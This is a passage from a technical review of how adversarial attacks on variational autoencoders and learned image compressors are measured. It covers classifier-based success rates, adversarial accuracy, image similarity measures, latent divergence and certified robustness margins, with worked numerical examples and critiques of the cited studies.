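The reconstructions were much less convincing. With 4 as the target, the rate on target after the loop was 0% from every source digit, and most of the reconstructions looked like a 5. The rate ranged from 0% to 12% with 8 as the target, and from 29% to 90% with 0 as the target. Success also depended on the direction of the attack, since 81% of attempts to turn an 8 into a 5 succeeded but only 2% of attempts to turn a 5 into an 8 did.

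Kos and colleagues attribute the poor reconstructions to the classifier, which sometimes gives confident labels to codes far from those of its training images. The decoder can't turn such codes into plausible digits, but an attacker who only needs to change the label has no reason to avoid them. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that fooling the classifier isn't guaranteed to fool the decoder. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an attack on an image tokenizer changed the label but left the reconstruction close to the original.

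The feedback loop only partly solves this, because it still relies on the encoder and classifier that the attacker is trying to fool. It can also miss damage. When Kos and colleagues used the classifier attack on 5s with 4 as the target, they saw that the reconstructions looked like 0s or 3s. Yet only about 3% of the attacked 5s lost their label after the loop, so the score showed almost no change.

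The problem may come from the second encoding. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that an ordinary VAE does not reliably encode its decoder's images back to the codes they came from. When they passed a coloured digit through a VAE repeatedly, the image drifted. The feedback loop relies on the second encoding to recover the original code. A separate classifier trained on pictures instead of codes would avoid the problem.

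### How much depends on one target image

Kos and colleagues ran the latent attack on MNIST with two kinds of target. One was the code of a single random image of the target digit, and the other was the average code of all training images of that digit. The choice made an enormous difference for the digit 8:

| Source digit | Random 8, ignoring target | Random 8, on target | Average 8, ignoring target | Average 8, on target |
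|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 12% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 47% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 55% | 53% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 98% | 95% |

The source digits not shown follow the same pattern. With the random 8, the rate on target was 0% from all nine digits. Judged by that rate alone, the attack failed completely, although it changed the label of every image that wasn't a zero.

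The row for zeros, where every attacked image kept its label, suggests an explanation. The rates would look exactly like this if the attack turned every original into much the same picture and the classifier labelled that picture 0. The attack may well have faithfully reproduced a target that the classifier misclassified. The classifier probably misclassified the random 3 too. Attacks aimed at it changed almost every label except those of the 5s, 98% of which stayed 5s, so the classifier seems to have labelled that 3 a 5.

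The average code isn't always the better target. When the target digit was 6, the random image gave a 100% rate on target from every source, while the average code gave between 53% and 100%.

The output attack varied just as widely. In one run against a single image of a 5, the rate on target was at least 86% from every source digit. In another run, which Kos and colleagues describe in the same words, it was between 1% and 59%, presumably because they had picked a different image of a 5. Within a run, all attacks aimed at the same digit use the same target image, so the nine rates for that digit are closer to one observation than to nine. A fairer test would use many target images and first check that the classifier labels each target's own reconstruction correctly.

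Kos and colleagues' table of results for the output attack repeats the latent attack's success rates for all 90 pairs of digits, to the last decimal. They say they expected this because the target images were the same, but a copying error seems more likely, since two searches with different losses are unlikely to agree so exactly. The comparison between the two attacks is therefore best ignored.

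### House numbers

On SVHN the classifier-based success rate was too low for the latent attack, whereas on MNIST the raw labels had given too high a rate for the classifier attack. When the latent attack targeted a zero, the classifier-based rate was only 48% to 71%, depending on the source digit, while Kos and colleagues judged about 85% of the results convincing by eye. For the output attack the two measures agreed, with about 5 in 100 successful by eye and 0% to 6% by the classifier.

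The latent attack therefore did far better on both measures, which differ only in its success rate. The attackers judged success by eye themselves, rather than asking independent viewers to rate the results. The latent attack also made larger changes to the input (2.80 compared with 2.36), which may account for some of its lead on both measures.

The output attack on SVHN also shows a problem with the rate that ignores the target. That rate was 32% to 41% for images of a 9 and 8% to 19% for images of a 1, almost regardless of the attacker's target digit. If the attack had caused these errors, the target should have mattered more. The classifier would probably have made most of them anyway on reconstructions of cluttered street photographs, and the formula doesn't subtract them. Measuring the same rate on unattacked images would give a baseline.

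### Meaning without appearance

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that the score measures whether the reconstruction belongs to the target's class, not whether it looks like the target. Kos and colleagues themselves describe an attacker who wants to change a digit's style but keep the digit the same, perhaps to help with a forgery. If the classifier labels digits, a perfect attack of this kind scores 0% on the rate that ignores the target.

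The other objection is that the score needs labelled images of both the target class and something to contrast it with. This is why Kos and colleagues did not apply it to faces.

A success rate read from a classifier has an advantage over pixel distance, which is a poor guide to meaning. In a black-and-white, MNIST-sized image with pixel values of 0 and 1, ten extra white pixels can be enough to close the gaps in a 3 and make it an 8, at an L2 distance of √10, or about 3.2. Moving a 1 with a stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall sideways by 2 pixels changes 80 pixels, for a distance of about 8.9, but it is still a 1. A good classifier labels both altered images correctly.

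The score is also automatic, which made it practical to compare several attacks across 90 pairs of digits. Kos and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use the classifier to discard most of the failures and keep most of the good forgeries.

Classifier labels can reveal damage to faces that distances miss. In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) ran untargeted attacks on β-VAEs trained on CelebA and compared the L2 distance between clean and attacked reconstructions for young and old men and women. Of the three values of β they tried (1, 5 and 10), 5 gave the smallest distances and narrowed the gaps between the groups. But age and gender classifiers showed that many of the reconstructions had come to resemble the majority group, and that older women were especially likely to be misclassified.

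### Adversarial accuracy

Later researchers mostly drop the feedback loop and report adversarial accuracy, the share of images that keep the correct label under attack. Cemgil et al. (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, already used a score of this kind for codes learned without labels. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* sets out the procedure in three steps:

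1. Train the autoencoder without reference to any classification task.
2. Freeze the encoder, and train a linear classifier on the mean of each image's code. This step uses only clean images.
3. For each test image, search for a distortion that changes the classifier's decision without changing any pixel value by more than ε.

Adversarial accuracy is then

A(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1[f(μ(xᵢ + dᵢ)) = yᵢ], with no entry of dᵢ larger than ε in size,

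where μ(x) is the mean of the code for x and dᵢ is the distortion the search found. High values indicate robustness here, whereas high success rates indicate vulnerability. A linear classifier only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the code, so the result depends mainly on the encoder. *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) follows the same protocol.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, word the definition differently. They say an image counts if it keeps the label the classifier gave it before the attack. Taken literally, this would put every model at or near 100% when ε is zero. But they report 90% for an unattacked VAE on MNIST, so they too seem to count correct labels.

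Ordinary VAEs do very badly by this measure. Cemgil and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits and used one classifier to predict the digit and another to predict the colour, both from the same codes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, digit accuracy fell from 93.8% without an attack to 5.8% at ε = 0.1 and 0% at ε = 0.2. Colour accuracy fell from 100% to 19.9% and then 2%. Adversarial accuracy therefore depends on the classification task as well as the encoder.

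The choice of classification task matters even more for faces. CelebA has no natural classes, so Cemgil and colleagues used 17 of its yes-or-no attributes. Their VAE, trained to encode its own decoder's images consistently, kept 91.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1 on whether a person had a moustache, but only 3.6% on whether the person was smiling. Some of this difference may have little to do with the encoder. Most people in the photographs have no moustache, so a classifier that nearly always predicted "no moustache" would usually be right, and an attack would rarely change its prediction.

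The result also depends on the strength of the attack. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) applies the approach to radio signals. At ε = 0.1, a VAE kept 84% accuracy against a single-step attack and 54% against one that takes many small steps.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose not to use adversarial accuracy because they considered it suited to targeted attacks, and a VAE has no target label. That seems too strict, because any wrong label counts as a success in Cemgil and colleagues' protocol, so the score requires a label for the original image but not a target label.

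A more serious limitation is that adversarial accuracy is computed without the decoder. It suits a system that sorts or recognises images by their codes, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know what a receiver will see. The classifier attack on MNIST reduced the autoencoder's adversarial accuracy to almost 0%, even for the target digits that hardly ever appeared in the reconstructions.

Kuzina and colleagues report adversarial accuracy alongside a direct comparison of pictures, and the two measures can give very different results. They tested a defence that shifts an attacked code towards codes that are more probable under the model, given the image. On coloured digits at ε = 0.1, the defence raised the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions from 0.36 to 0.96 on MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM that equals 1 for identical images. Adversarial accuracy on the digits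 rose only from 4% to 16%. Even without an attack, the defence cut accuracy from 100% to 42%, so the classifier evidently did not work well on the shifted codes. The two scores come from separate attacks, one on the encoder and one on the classifier, but whether the defence counts as a success still depends on whether a user needs the labels or only the pictures.

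## Distances between codes and similarity of reconstructions

Two kinds of score need no labels. Latent distance measures how far an attack moved the code, and image similarity measures how much it changed the reconstructed image. Kuzina and colleagues calculate both for the same attacks, and one can indicate a strong attack when the other indicates a weak one.

### SSIM, MS-SSIM and LPIPS

L2 distance adds up pixel errors without regard to their arrangement. The structural similarity index, SSIM, instead compares small matching patches of two images. Suppose the two patches have mean brightness m and n, variances v and w, and covariance c, which is large when the same pixels are bright in both. Then

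SSIM = (2mn + k₁)(2c + k₂) / [(m² + n² + k₁)(v + w + k₂)].

The constants k₁ and k₂ prevent division by zero. For pixel values from 0 to 1, they are normally 0.0001 and 0.0009. The terms with k₁ compare brightness, and the terms with k₂ compare contrast and pattern. An image's score is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1.

Each of these changes to a four-pixel patch has an L2 distance of 0.2:

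| Original patch | Altered patch | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.89 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.08 |

SSIM barely changes when brightness shifts evenly, but it drops sharply when noise appears in a flat area. It does not measure whether two images show the same thing, so altering one digit on a page of text barely lowers the average score, while moving the whole page sideways by a few pixels can lower it a lot.

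MS-SSIM, which Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik introduced in 2003, repeats the comparison at several scales, usually five. It compares contrast and pattern at full size, then halves both images and compares them again at each smaller scale. It compares brightness only at the coarsest scale. The score is the product of the results, each raised to a power that sets its weight. In the standard version the finest scale has a weight of 0.045 and the middle one 0.300, so very fine noise, which is often what an attacker adds to the input, has little effect on the score. The standard version doesn't work on very small images, because halving a 28-by-28 image four times leaves less than two pixels a side.

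LPIPS compares the responses of a trained vision network to the two images:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the features from several layers.
2. Scale the feature vector at each position to length 1, and subtract one image's vectors from the other's.
3. Weight the differences, square them, average over positions and add up the layers.

LPIPS gives identical images a score of 0, and higher scores mean greater differences. Its weights come from training on people's judgements of which of two distorted images is closer to an original. LPIPS ignores anything the network's features don't respond to. Because the network learned from photographs, its features may suit faces better than handwritten digits.

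### Four measurements of one attack

Write SKL for the KL divergence averaged over both directions, S for MS-SSIM and, as before, r(x) for the reconstruction of x. Kuzina and colleagues measure the change in the code by

Ω = Σ SKL[q(z|x + d), q(z|x)],

with the sum running over all originals and all attacks on each. The values they report are averages. A large Ω means that the attack moved the code far from the original's. They then compare images in three ways:

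- S(x, x + d), the similarity of the original and the attacked input
- S(r(x), r(x + d)), the similarity of their reconstructions
- S(r(t), r(x + d)), the similarity of the attacked reconstruction to the target's reconstruction

In a successful attack, the first value is close to 1 and the second is small, so a nearly unchanged input produces a very different output. For a targeted attack, the third value must also be large. This definition does not use Ω.

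An attacked image's similarity to its original can't be used to judge whether the attack succeeded without also checking whether the codes match. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes attacks that try to make an image compress to exactly the same bits as a different image. On one compressor, the attacked images had an average MS-SSIM of 0.75 to their originals with the paper's new attack, and 0.74 and 0.69 with two standard attacks, which never produced a match.

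### Clothing images and the effect of β

Kuzina and colleagues ran their first experiments on Fashion MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained convolutional VAEs with a code of 128 numbers and values of β from 0.5 to 10. Their targeted attacks paired each of 50 originals with each of 10 targets, giving 500 attacked images.

For untargeted attacks, they made six attacked images from each of the 50 originals, 300 in all, because different starting points led to different results. These attacks look for the distortion d that moves the mean of the code furthest. To save time, they approximate the change in the mean linearly, as J·d, where the matrix J records how much each number in the mean changes with each pixel. J needs calculating only once per original. The approximation leaves out the code's standard deviations, so an untargeted attack doesn't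 quite maximise Ω, the later measure of its effect, which includes them.

As β rose, Ω fell, so the encoder appeared more robust, but the reconstructions did not show this improvement. The attacked reconstructions were still closer to the target's reconstruction than to the original's, and the attacker didn't need a more visible distortion. Untargeted attacks also still succeeded at high β.

The fall in Ω probably has more to do with the codes than with the attacks. A perfect targeted attack gives the altered image the target's code, so its Ω equals the divergence between the original's code and the target's. Raising β brings all codes closer to the prior, and so to one another. In these models, the average divergence from the prior fell from 15.1 at β = 1 to 3.9 at β = 10. Suppose two one-dimensional codes have means 2 apart. Their divergence is 8 if both standard deviations are 0.5, but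 3.1 if both are 0.8. An attack that turns one code into the other is equally successful in both cases, yet Ω is less than half as large in the second. Dividing Ω by the divergence between the original's and the target's codes would remove this effect, much as the AUDDC divides by distances between reconstructions.

β can also affect the image comparisons. Higher values made the models fit the data less well, and blurrier reconstructions tend to resemble one another. This could raise the similarity to the target even without an attack, though it would also raise the similarity to the original.

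### Faces and the depth of the attack

The second experiment used NVAE, the deep hierarchical model, trained on CelebA. Fifteen originals and three targets gave 45 attacks for each setting. Kuzina and colleagues found that an effective attack has to concentrate on the top levels of the hierarchy. They assume that the lower levels hold fine details, which are less useful to the attacker. They varied how many of the top levels the attack tried to match:

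| Levels attacked | Ω | Attacked and target reconstructions | Original and attacked input | Their reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The inputs hardly changed in any of the four settings. Attacking two levels gave the best match to the target, with an Ω of 281. Attacking eight levels gave the highest Ω, nearly three times as large, but the worst match. This was also the only setting in which the attacked reconstruction was more similar to the original's reconstruction (0.46) than to the target's (0.42).

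Part of the rise in Ω may be an artefact of summing over more levels. The attack's objective sums divergences over the levels it targets, but the article doesn't specify which levels Ω covers. If Ω covers only the attacked levels, its value in the last row is a sum over eight levels and its value in the first row covers only one, so the four values don't measure the same thing.

The similarities to the target also lack a baseline. CelebA photographs all show a face in roughly the same position, so even two unrelated photographs are somewhat similar. The article doesn't report how similar the reconstructions of the original and the target are without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.42 is due to the attack.

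A separate check suggests attacked images can be unusual even when they look normal. Kuzina and colleagues scored how poorly NVAE explains each image, replacing the codes of some levels with the prior. The attacked images scored as more anomalous than real photographs no matter how many levels the researchers replaced.

### Why a latent distance need not predict a visible change

The divergence between two codes depends only on the encoder, but how visibly the image changes also depends on the decoder. For example, a code might consist of two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, where the decoder uses the first to control a smile and the second to tint the background very slightly. Moving either mean by 0.3 adds 4.5 to the divergence, but a viewer would notice only the change to the smile.

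The divergence also responds to changes that may not affect the reconstruction. If an attack leaves a mean unchanged but raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5, the averaged divergence is 5.76. An autoencoder that decodes the mean, as Kos and colleagues' did, would still return exactly the same image.

Real decoders can flatten some directions of the code almost completely. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues analyse decoders with ill-conditioned layers, which stretch some directions strongly and nearly flatten others. An output attack on such a network can stall because the gradient used to change the pixels shrinks as it passes back through the decoder. The gradient from the latent code doesn't pass through the decoder and stays strong, so they use it to keep the attack going. The flattening also means that shifting the code along a nearly flattened direction raises Ω but barely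 alters the image.

Where the decoder is steep, by contrast, a small latent change changes the picture greatly. Ω can still help diagnose an encoder, but it can't replace looking at the output.

### Attacks made directly on the code

Lu and Chen call their area score for attacks on the code itself AADDC. The area lies above the limit line of 0.4 for SSIM and below the line of 0.15 for LPIPS, so a larger area means a more robust model in both versions.

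The experiments covered a standard VAE and two variants that replace the KL penalty. MMD-VAE uses the maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and SWT-VAE uses a statistical test of whether the codes follow a Gaussian. The codes had 10 numbers for MNIST, 30 for Fashion MNIST and 128 for CelebA. The attack took 10 steps towards an all-black picture. On MNIST, a change of size 1 to the code was enough to turn the standard VAE's reconstructions almost completely black.

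| Dataset and measure | Standard VAE | MMD-VAE | SWT-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LPIPS | 0.098 | 0.069 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, SSIM | 0.378 | 0.305 | 0.514 |
| Fashion MNIST, LPIPS | 0.098 | 0.115 | 0.098 |
| Fashion MNIST, SSIM | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.262 |
| CelebA, LPIPS | 0.134 | 0.115 | 0.122 |
| CelebA, SSIM | 0.433 | 0.438 | 0.435 |

The two versions give the same order on MNIST. Since the changes there ranged from 0 to 1, the largest possible areas are 0.15 for LPIPS and 0.6 for SSIM. SWT-VAE reaches 86% of the maximum on both. On Fashion MNIST, MMD-VAE scores highest with LPIPS and the other two tie, whereas SWT-VAE scores very slightly higher than the others with SSIM. On CelebA the order reverses, but the SSIM scores are nearly equal.

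Even the agreement on MNIST is unreliable. Lu and Chen later scored MMD-VAE and SWT-VAE again, with what they describe as the same attack settings and limit lines. This time the two models scored almost identically, at 0.0431 and 0.0432 by LPIPS and 0.1830 and 0.1833 by SSIM. They don't explain why the earlier clear gap disappeared. Differences between training runs may matter more here than the choice of image measure.

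The second set of scores comes from comparing deterministic autoencoders, whose codes are single points, with the matching VAEs. The deterministic autoencoders scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by LPIPS and by SSIM. For the MMD models, the advantage by LPIPS was about 14% on MNIST but only 0.3% on CelebA.

In another experiment, Lu and Chen used four image measures to rank the robustness of β-TCVAEs at five settings of β. The β-TCVAE is a relative of the β-VAE in which β multiplies only the part of the penalty that discourages dependence between the numbers in the code. The most robust setting was β = 1 by LPIPS, but β = 5 by SSIM and by PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure. β = 50 was the least robust by all three measures, but the second most robust by FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images instead of comparing matching pairs.

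Another weakness of these curves is that their horizontal axis shows the ordinary distance between the original and altered codes, which depends on the scale of the code. If an encoder multiplied every number in its codes by 10 and the decoder divided them by 10, the images would stay the same, but the network would look ten times harder to attack. Keeping all codes near the same prior reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ω avoids it because rescaling a code doesn't change the KL divergence.

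### Several measures at once in image compression

Research on learned image compression offers the widest comparisons of image measures under attack. A learned compressor is an autoencoder that rounds its latent code and packs it into as few bits as possible. Most of this work reports PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1/e),

where e is the root-mean-square error. An error of 0.1 gives 20 decibels (dB) and an error of 0.01 gives 40, so higher values mean closer images.

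The measures agree when one attack is clearly stronger. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made compressors output a different photograph of the attacker's choosing. They used 22 originals and two targets, all 768-by-512 images from the Kodak collection, and changed no pixel value by more than 0.08. Because a compressor normally copies its input, attacks with a fixed step size tended either to get stuck fading the original towards the target or to overshoot the narrow regions where the compressor amplifies a distortion. The new attack starts with large steps to find such a region, then repeatedly halves them. On four compressors, its reconstructions were closer to the target than those of the fixed-step attacks by PSNR, MS-SSIM, LPIPS and CLIP similarity. CLIP similarity compares the codes that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, assigns to the two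 images.

Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, scored a defence against this attack with the same four measures. The defence nudges each input in a direction that improves its reconstruction and shrinks the file. The attacks did not take the defence into account. On each of three compressors, all four measures put the defence first, added random noise second and no protection last. Comparisons between compressors are less consistent:

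| Compressor and protection | PSNR | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCAE with the defence | 21.7 | 0.717 | 0.615 | 0.871 |
| CCA with random noise | 21.5 | 0.834 | 0.180 | 0.940 |

The two results have almost the same PSNR, with DCAE slightly ahead. CCA does better on the other measures, and its LPIPS distance is less than a third of DCAE's. DCAE compresses much harder, using 0.106 bits per pixel on clean images compared with CCA's 0.720, so some of the gap probably comes from detail that DCAE discards even without an attack.

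Which of two attacks on the same compressor appears more damaging can also depend on the metric. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) hides distortion in an image's wavelet coefficients, which describe its detail at several scales, and compares this attack with a version that works directly on pixels. On the compressor Cheng2020-Attention, the wavelet attack lowered PSNR to 25.2 dB and the pixel attack to 32.1 dB. The wavelet attack was also more damaging by VIF, an estimate of how much visual information survives (0.839 against 0.929), but less damaging by SSIM (0.970 against 0.944).

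The SSIM scores for the pixel attack varied by about 0.056, so that reversal may be chance. PSNR is also biased here, because the wavelet attack explicitly targets 25 dB. Still, one would expect a low PSNR with a high SSIM if the damage were a broad shift in brightness or lay in a small part of the picture.

The largest comparison is by Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025), in *NIC-RobustBench*, who tested 47 variants of 10 types of compressor. Their main score combines the first two of Kuzina and colleagues' comparisons:

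Δ = S(x, x + d) − S(r(x), r(x + d)),

where S can be any similarity measure. A positive Δ means that the compressor amplified the distortion, and a negative one means that it dampened it. The NVAE attacks above would score 0.74, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.53. A second score,

δ = S(x, r(x)) − S(x + d, r(x + d)),

measures how much worse the compressor reproduces an attacked input than a clean one, and ignores how visible the attack is. The two scores were most closely related when S was VMAF, a quality measure that Netflix developed for video, with a rank correlation of 0.783.

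The choice of S can even change the sign of Δ. Δ, averaged over the attacks that aim to spoil the reconstruction, was positive for all 47 variants when S was VMAF but negative for 39 of them when S was SSIM. SSIM's sensitivity to noise in flat areas may explain this. Slight noise in a plain sky sharply lowers the similarity of the inputs, and a compressor that smooths the sky raises the similarity again, even if it introduces faults elsewhere.

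The robustness ranking can depend on the quality metric. One variant of the JPEG AI standard, at its highest bit rate, was the second most robust of the 47 on Δ and the fifth on δ when measured with VMAF, but 43rd and 46th when measured with SSIM.

PSNR has no upper limit and keeps rising as two images become indistinguishable, whereas SSIM stops at 1. If a compressor turns an error of 0.0001 into one of 0.0005, PSNR drops by 14 dB, from 80 to 66, though nobody could see either error. This shows up in the results for an attack called MADC against one variant of CDC, a compressor that decodes with a diffusion model. MADC's Δ was 35.7 dB by PSNR, about twice that of any other attack, but 0.047 by SSIM, the second smallest of the nine attacks.

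## Margins and certificates that need no attack

Every score so far starts from an attack, so a poor search for distortions can make a weak autoencoder look strong. A certificate avoids this problem because it is calculated from the network itself. It proves that no distortion up to a certain size can change the output by more than a stated amount. For a classifier, the label must stay the same. An autoencoder has no label, and a VAE's reconstruction is partly random, so a certificate for a VAE has to allow some change in the output and state its guarantee as a probability.

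### r-robustness and the margin

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, call a VAE r-robust to a distortion d if the attacked reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the clean one:

P(‖dec(z) − dec(μ(x))‖ ≤ r) > ½, where z is a sample from the code of x + d.

Here r is an L2 distance that the researcher chooses. The clean reconstruction comes from the mean of the code, μ(x), so it is always the same. If 70 out of 100 reconstructions of an attacked digit land within a distance of 4 from the clean reconstruction, the VAE is r-robust to that distortion at r = 4, but it is not if only 40 do.

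The margin R of an image is the largest value for which the VAE is r-robust to every distortion smaller than R. Averaging the margin over a dataset gives a single score for the VAE.

If r is too small, a VAE can fail without any attack, because its own randomness scatters the reconstructions too widely. Camuto and colleagues derive a minimum of √(2T) for r, where T is the sum of the pixel variances caused by this randomness. They call this minimum necessary, but they prove only, using Markov's inequality, that a larger r is sufficient. For example, if the reconstruction varies in a single direction, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, more than half of the samples fall within 0.68, but the formula gives a minimum of 1.41.

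### What the encoder's noise and sensitivity contribute

For a Gaussian encoder, Camuto and colleagues prove that, for small distortions,

R ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

The smallest standard deviation in the code is σ_min, and p is the probability that an unattacked reconstruction stays within r. The function Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. J is the matrix of pixel sensitivities that Kuzina and colleagues also use, known as the encoder's Jacobian, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The argument has three steps:

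1. Without an attack, a share p of the samples decodes to an acceptable image. The attacker has to bring this share down to one half.
2. The decoder could be anything, so the proof assumes the worst one. A flat boundary separates the acceptable codes from the unacceptable ones, and it lies across the dimension in which the code varies least. The attacker then has to shift the code by σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p).
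3. A distortion of size s shifts the mean by at most about ‖J‖ · s. Dividing the required shift by ‖J‖ gives the smallest distortion that could succeed.

With σ_min = 0.2, p = 0.9 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the margin is at least 0.51. A noisier code raises this bound as long as the reconstructions stay good. If σ_min doubles to 0.4 but p drops to 0.6, the bound falls to 0.20.

The bound is guaranteed only where J describes the encoder accurately, which may be only near the original image. It also assumes that the attack changes the code's mean but not its standard deviations. Camuto and colleagues tested this assumption with attacks of size up to 10 and found that most of the damage came from changes to the mean.

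They then compared the bound with margins measured by an untargeted output attack, which they call "maximum damage". They lowered the permitted distortion until the attack no longer drove half of the reconstructions beyond r. They tested five networks on 25 images each, using MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The measured margin rose almost in proportion to the bound, and the two were fairly close. A better attack might have succeeded with less distortion, so the measured margins are probably somewhat too high.

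Camuto and colleagues also added a constant of up to 1 to every standard deviation of the encoder's noise, which increased the measured margin on MNIST at r = 4. Raising β in a β-VAE also increased the margin, since it made the code noisier and the encoder less sensitive. Kuzina and colleagues, however, found that a higher β did little to protect reconstructions. The blur from a high β may explain part of the difference, because blurry reconstructions more easily stay within a fixed r.

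### The encoder's most sensitive directions

‖J‖ combines the encoder's sensitivity to every possible change, but an attacker needs only the one change that moves the code furthest. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, find it without running a search. For a small distortion d, the squared change in the code is approximately

dᵀGd, with G = JᵀJ + KᵀK,

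where K is the same kind of matrix as J, but for the standard deviations. The eigenvectors of G are patterns of pixel changes, and each eigenvalue is the square of the factor by which the encoder amplifies that pattern.

Suppose an image has two pixels. Changing the first moves the code three times as far as the pixel moves, and changing the second moves the code half as far, in a separate dimension. The eigenvalues are then 9 and 0.25. A distortion of 0.1 moves the code by 0.3 if the attacker applies it all to the first pixel, and by 0.05 if the attacker applies it all to the second. Khan and Storkey's main score is the largest eigenvalue, called the spectral radius, which is 9 here. Lower values indicate a more robust encoder.

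Khan and Storkey found that a single step in the most sensitive direction spoiled reconstructions on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CelebA, while the inputs looked almost unchanged. They also trained VAEs on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10. As β rose, the spectral radius fell and it took a larger step to damage the reconstruction.

Replacing ‖J‖ with the square root of the spectral radius of JᵀJ, its largest eigenvalue, would improve Camuto and colleagues' bound. The square of ‖J‖ is the sum of all the eigenvalues, but only the largest limits how far a distortion can shift the mean. If a code of 20 numbers has 20 equally sensitive directions, ‖J‖ overstates the possible shift by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and the bound is smaller than it needs to be by the same factor.

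Khan and Storkey's other score, the von Neumann entropy −Σ λ ln λ over the eigenvalues λ, is harder to interpret. They take a high value to mean that a few directions dominate. But when the eigenvalues add up to 1, as the usual definition requires, the entropy is highest when all directions are equal. For example, it is 0.69 for eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. If the eigenvalues are not rescaled to add up to 1, the score depends on both their overall size and how uneven they are.

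The spectral radius describes only small changes, so it is not a certificate. In the main experiments, it measures how far the code moves, which need not match how much the picture changes. Khan and Storkey also computed a version that includes the decoder's sensitivity, and it gave higher values. They considered only untargeted attacks.

### Certificates chosen before training

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, wanted a guarantee that a designer could choose in advance and that would hold for every image. They replaced "more likely than not" with a chosen probability ε. A VAE is (r, ε)-robust to a distortion if the attacked and clean reconstructions, both random samples, are within r of each other with probability above ε. The (r, ε) margin is again the size below which the VAE is robust in this sense to every distortion.

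Barrett and colleagues limit how strongly the networks can amplify any change to their input. A function is M-Lipschitz if its outputs never differ by more than M times the difference between its inputs. This limit applies to all inputs, whereas J describes the encoder only near one image. To enforce the limit, they force each layer's weights to preserve lengths and then multiply the layer's output by a fixed factor. Three layers, each with a factor of 2, give a network with a limit of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

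Suppose the decoder has a limit of a and the encoder's mean a limit of b, and that the code's standard deviations σ are the same for every image. Then

R ≥ √((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

The formula follows from the average squared distance between the two codes, which is at most b²s² + 4‖σ‖² for a distortion of size s. Markov's inequality then limits how often the codes are more than r/a apart. If they are closer than that, the decoder's reconstructions are at most r apart. A second formula, based on a different inequality, sometimes gives a larger margin, and the certificate is the larger of the two.

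For an invented example, let r = 8, ε = 0.5, ‖σ‖ = 0.5 and a = b = 2, with a code of 10 numbers. Then r/a is 4, and half its square is 8. Subtracting 4 × 0.25 leaves 7, and √7 / 2 is about 1.32. No distortion smaller than 1.32 can push half of the reconstructions more than 8 away. The second formula gives only 0.31. Changing one setting at a time has large effects:

| Change to the example | Certified margin |
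|---|---|
| None | 1.32 |
| Both Lipschitz limits raised from 2 to 4 | 0.25 |
| ε raised from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.39 |
| ‖σ‖ raised from 0.5 to 1.5 | No certificate |

Noise in the code only lowers this margin. It can raise Camuto and colleagues' bound, because their proof allows for a decoder that changes abruptly and noise smooths those changes. Lipschitz limits already prevent abrupt changes in Barrett and colleagues' decoder, so noise uses up part of the permitted distance. In their experiments, the noise mattered much less than the Lipschitz limits.

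If the standard deviations vary between images, the margin for one image is the positive solution s of

(b² + c²)s² + 4c‖σ‖s + 4‖σ‖² = (1 − ε)(r/a)²,

where c is the Lipschitz limit on the standard deviations. The lemma in the article omits the square in 4‖σ‖², but the derivation includes it.

### How loose the certificates are

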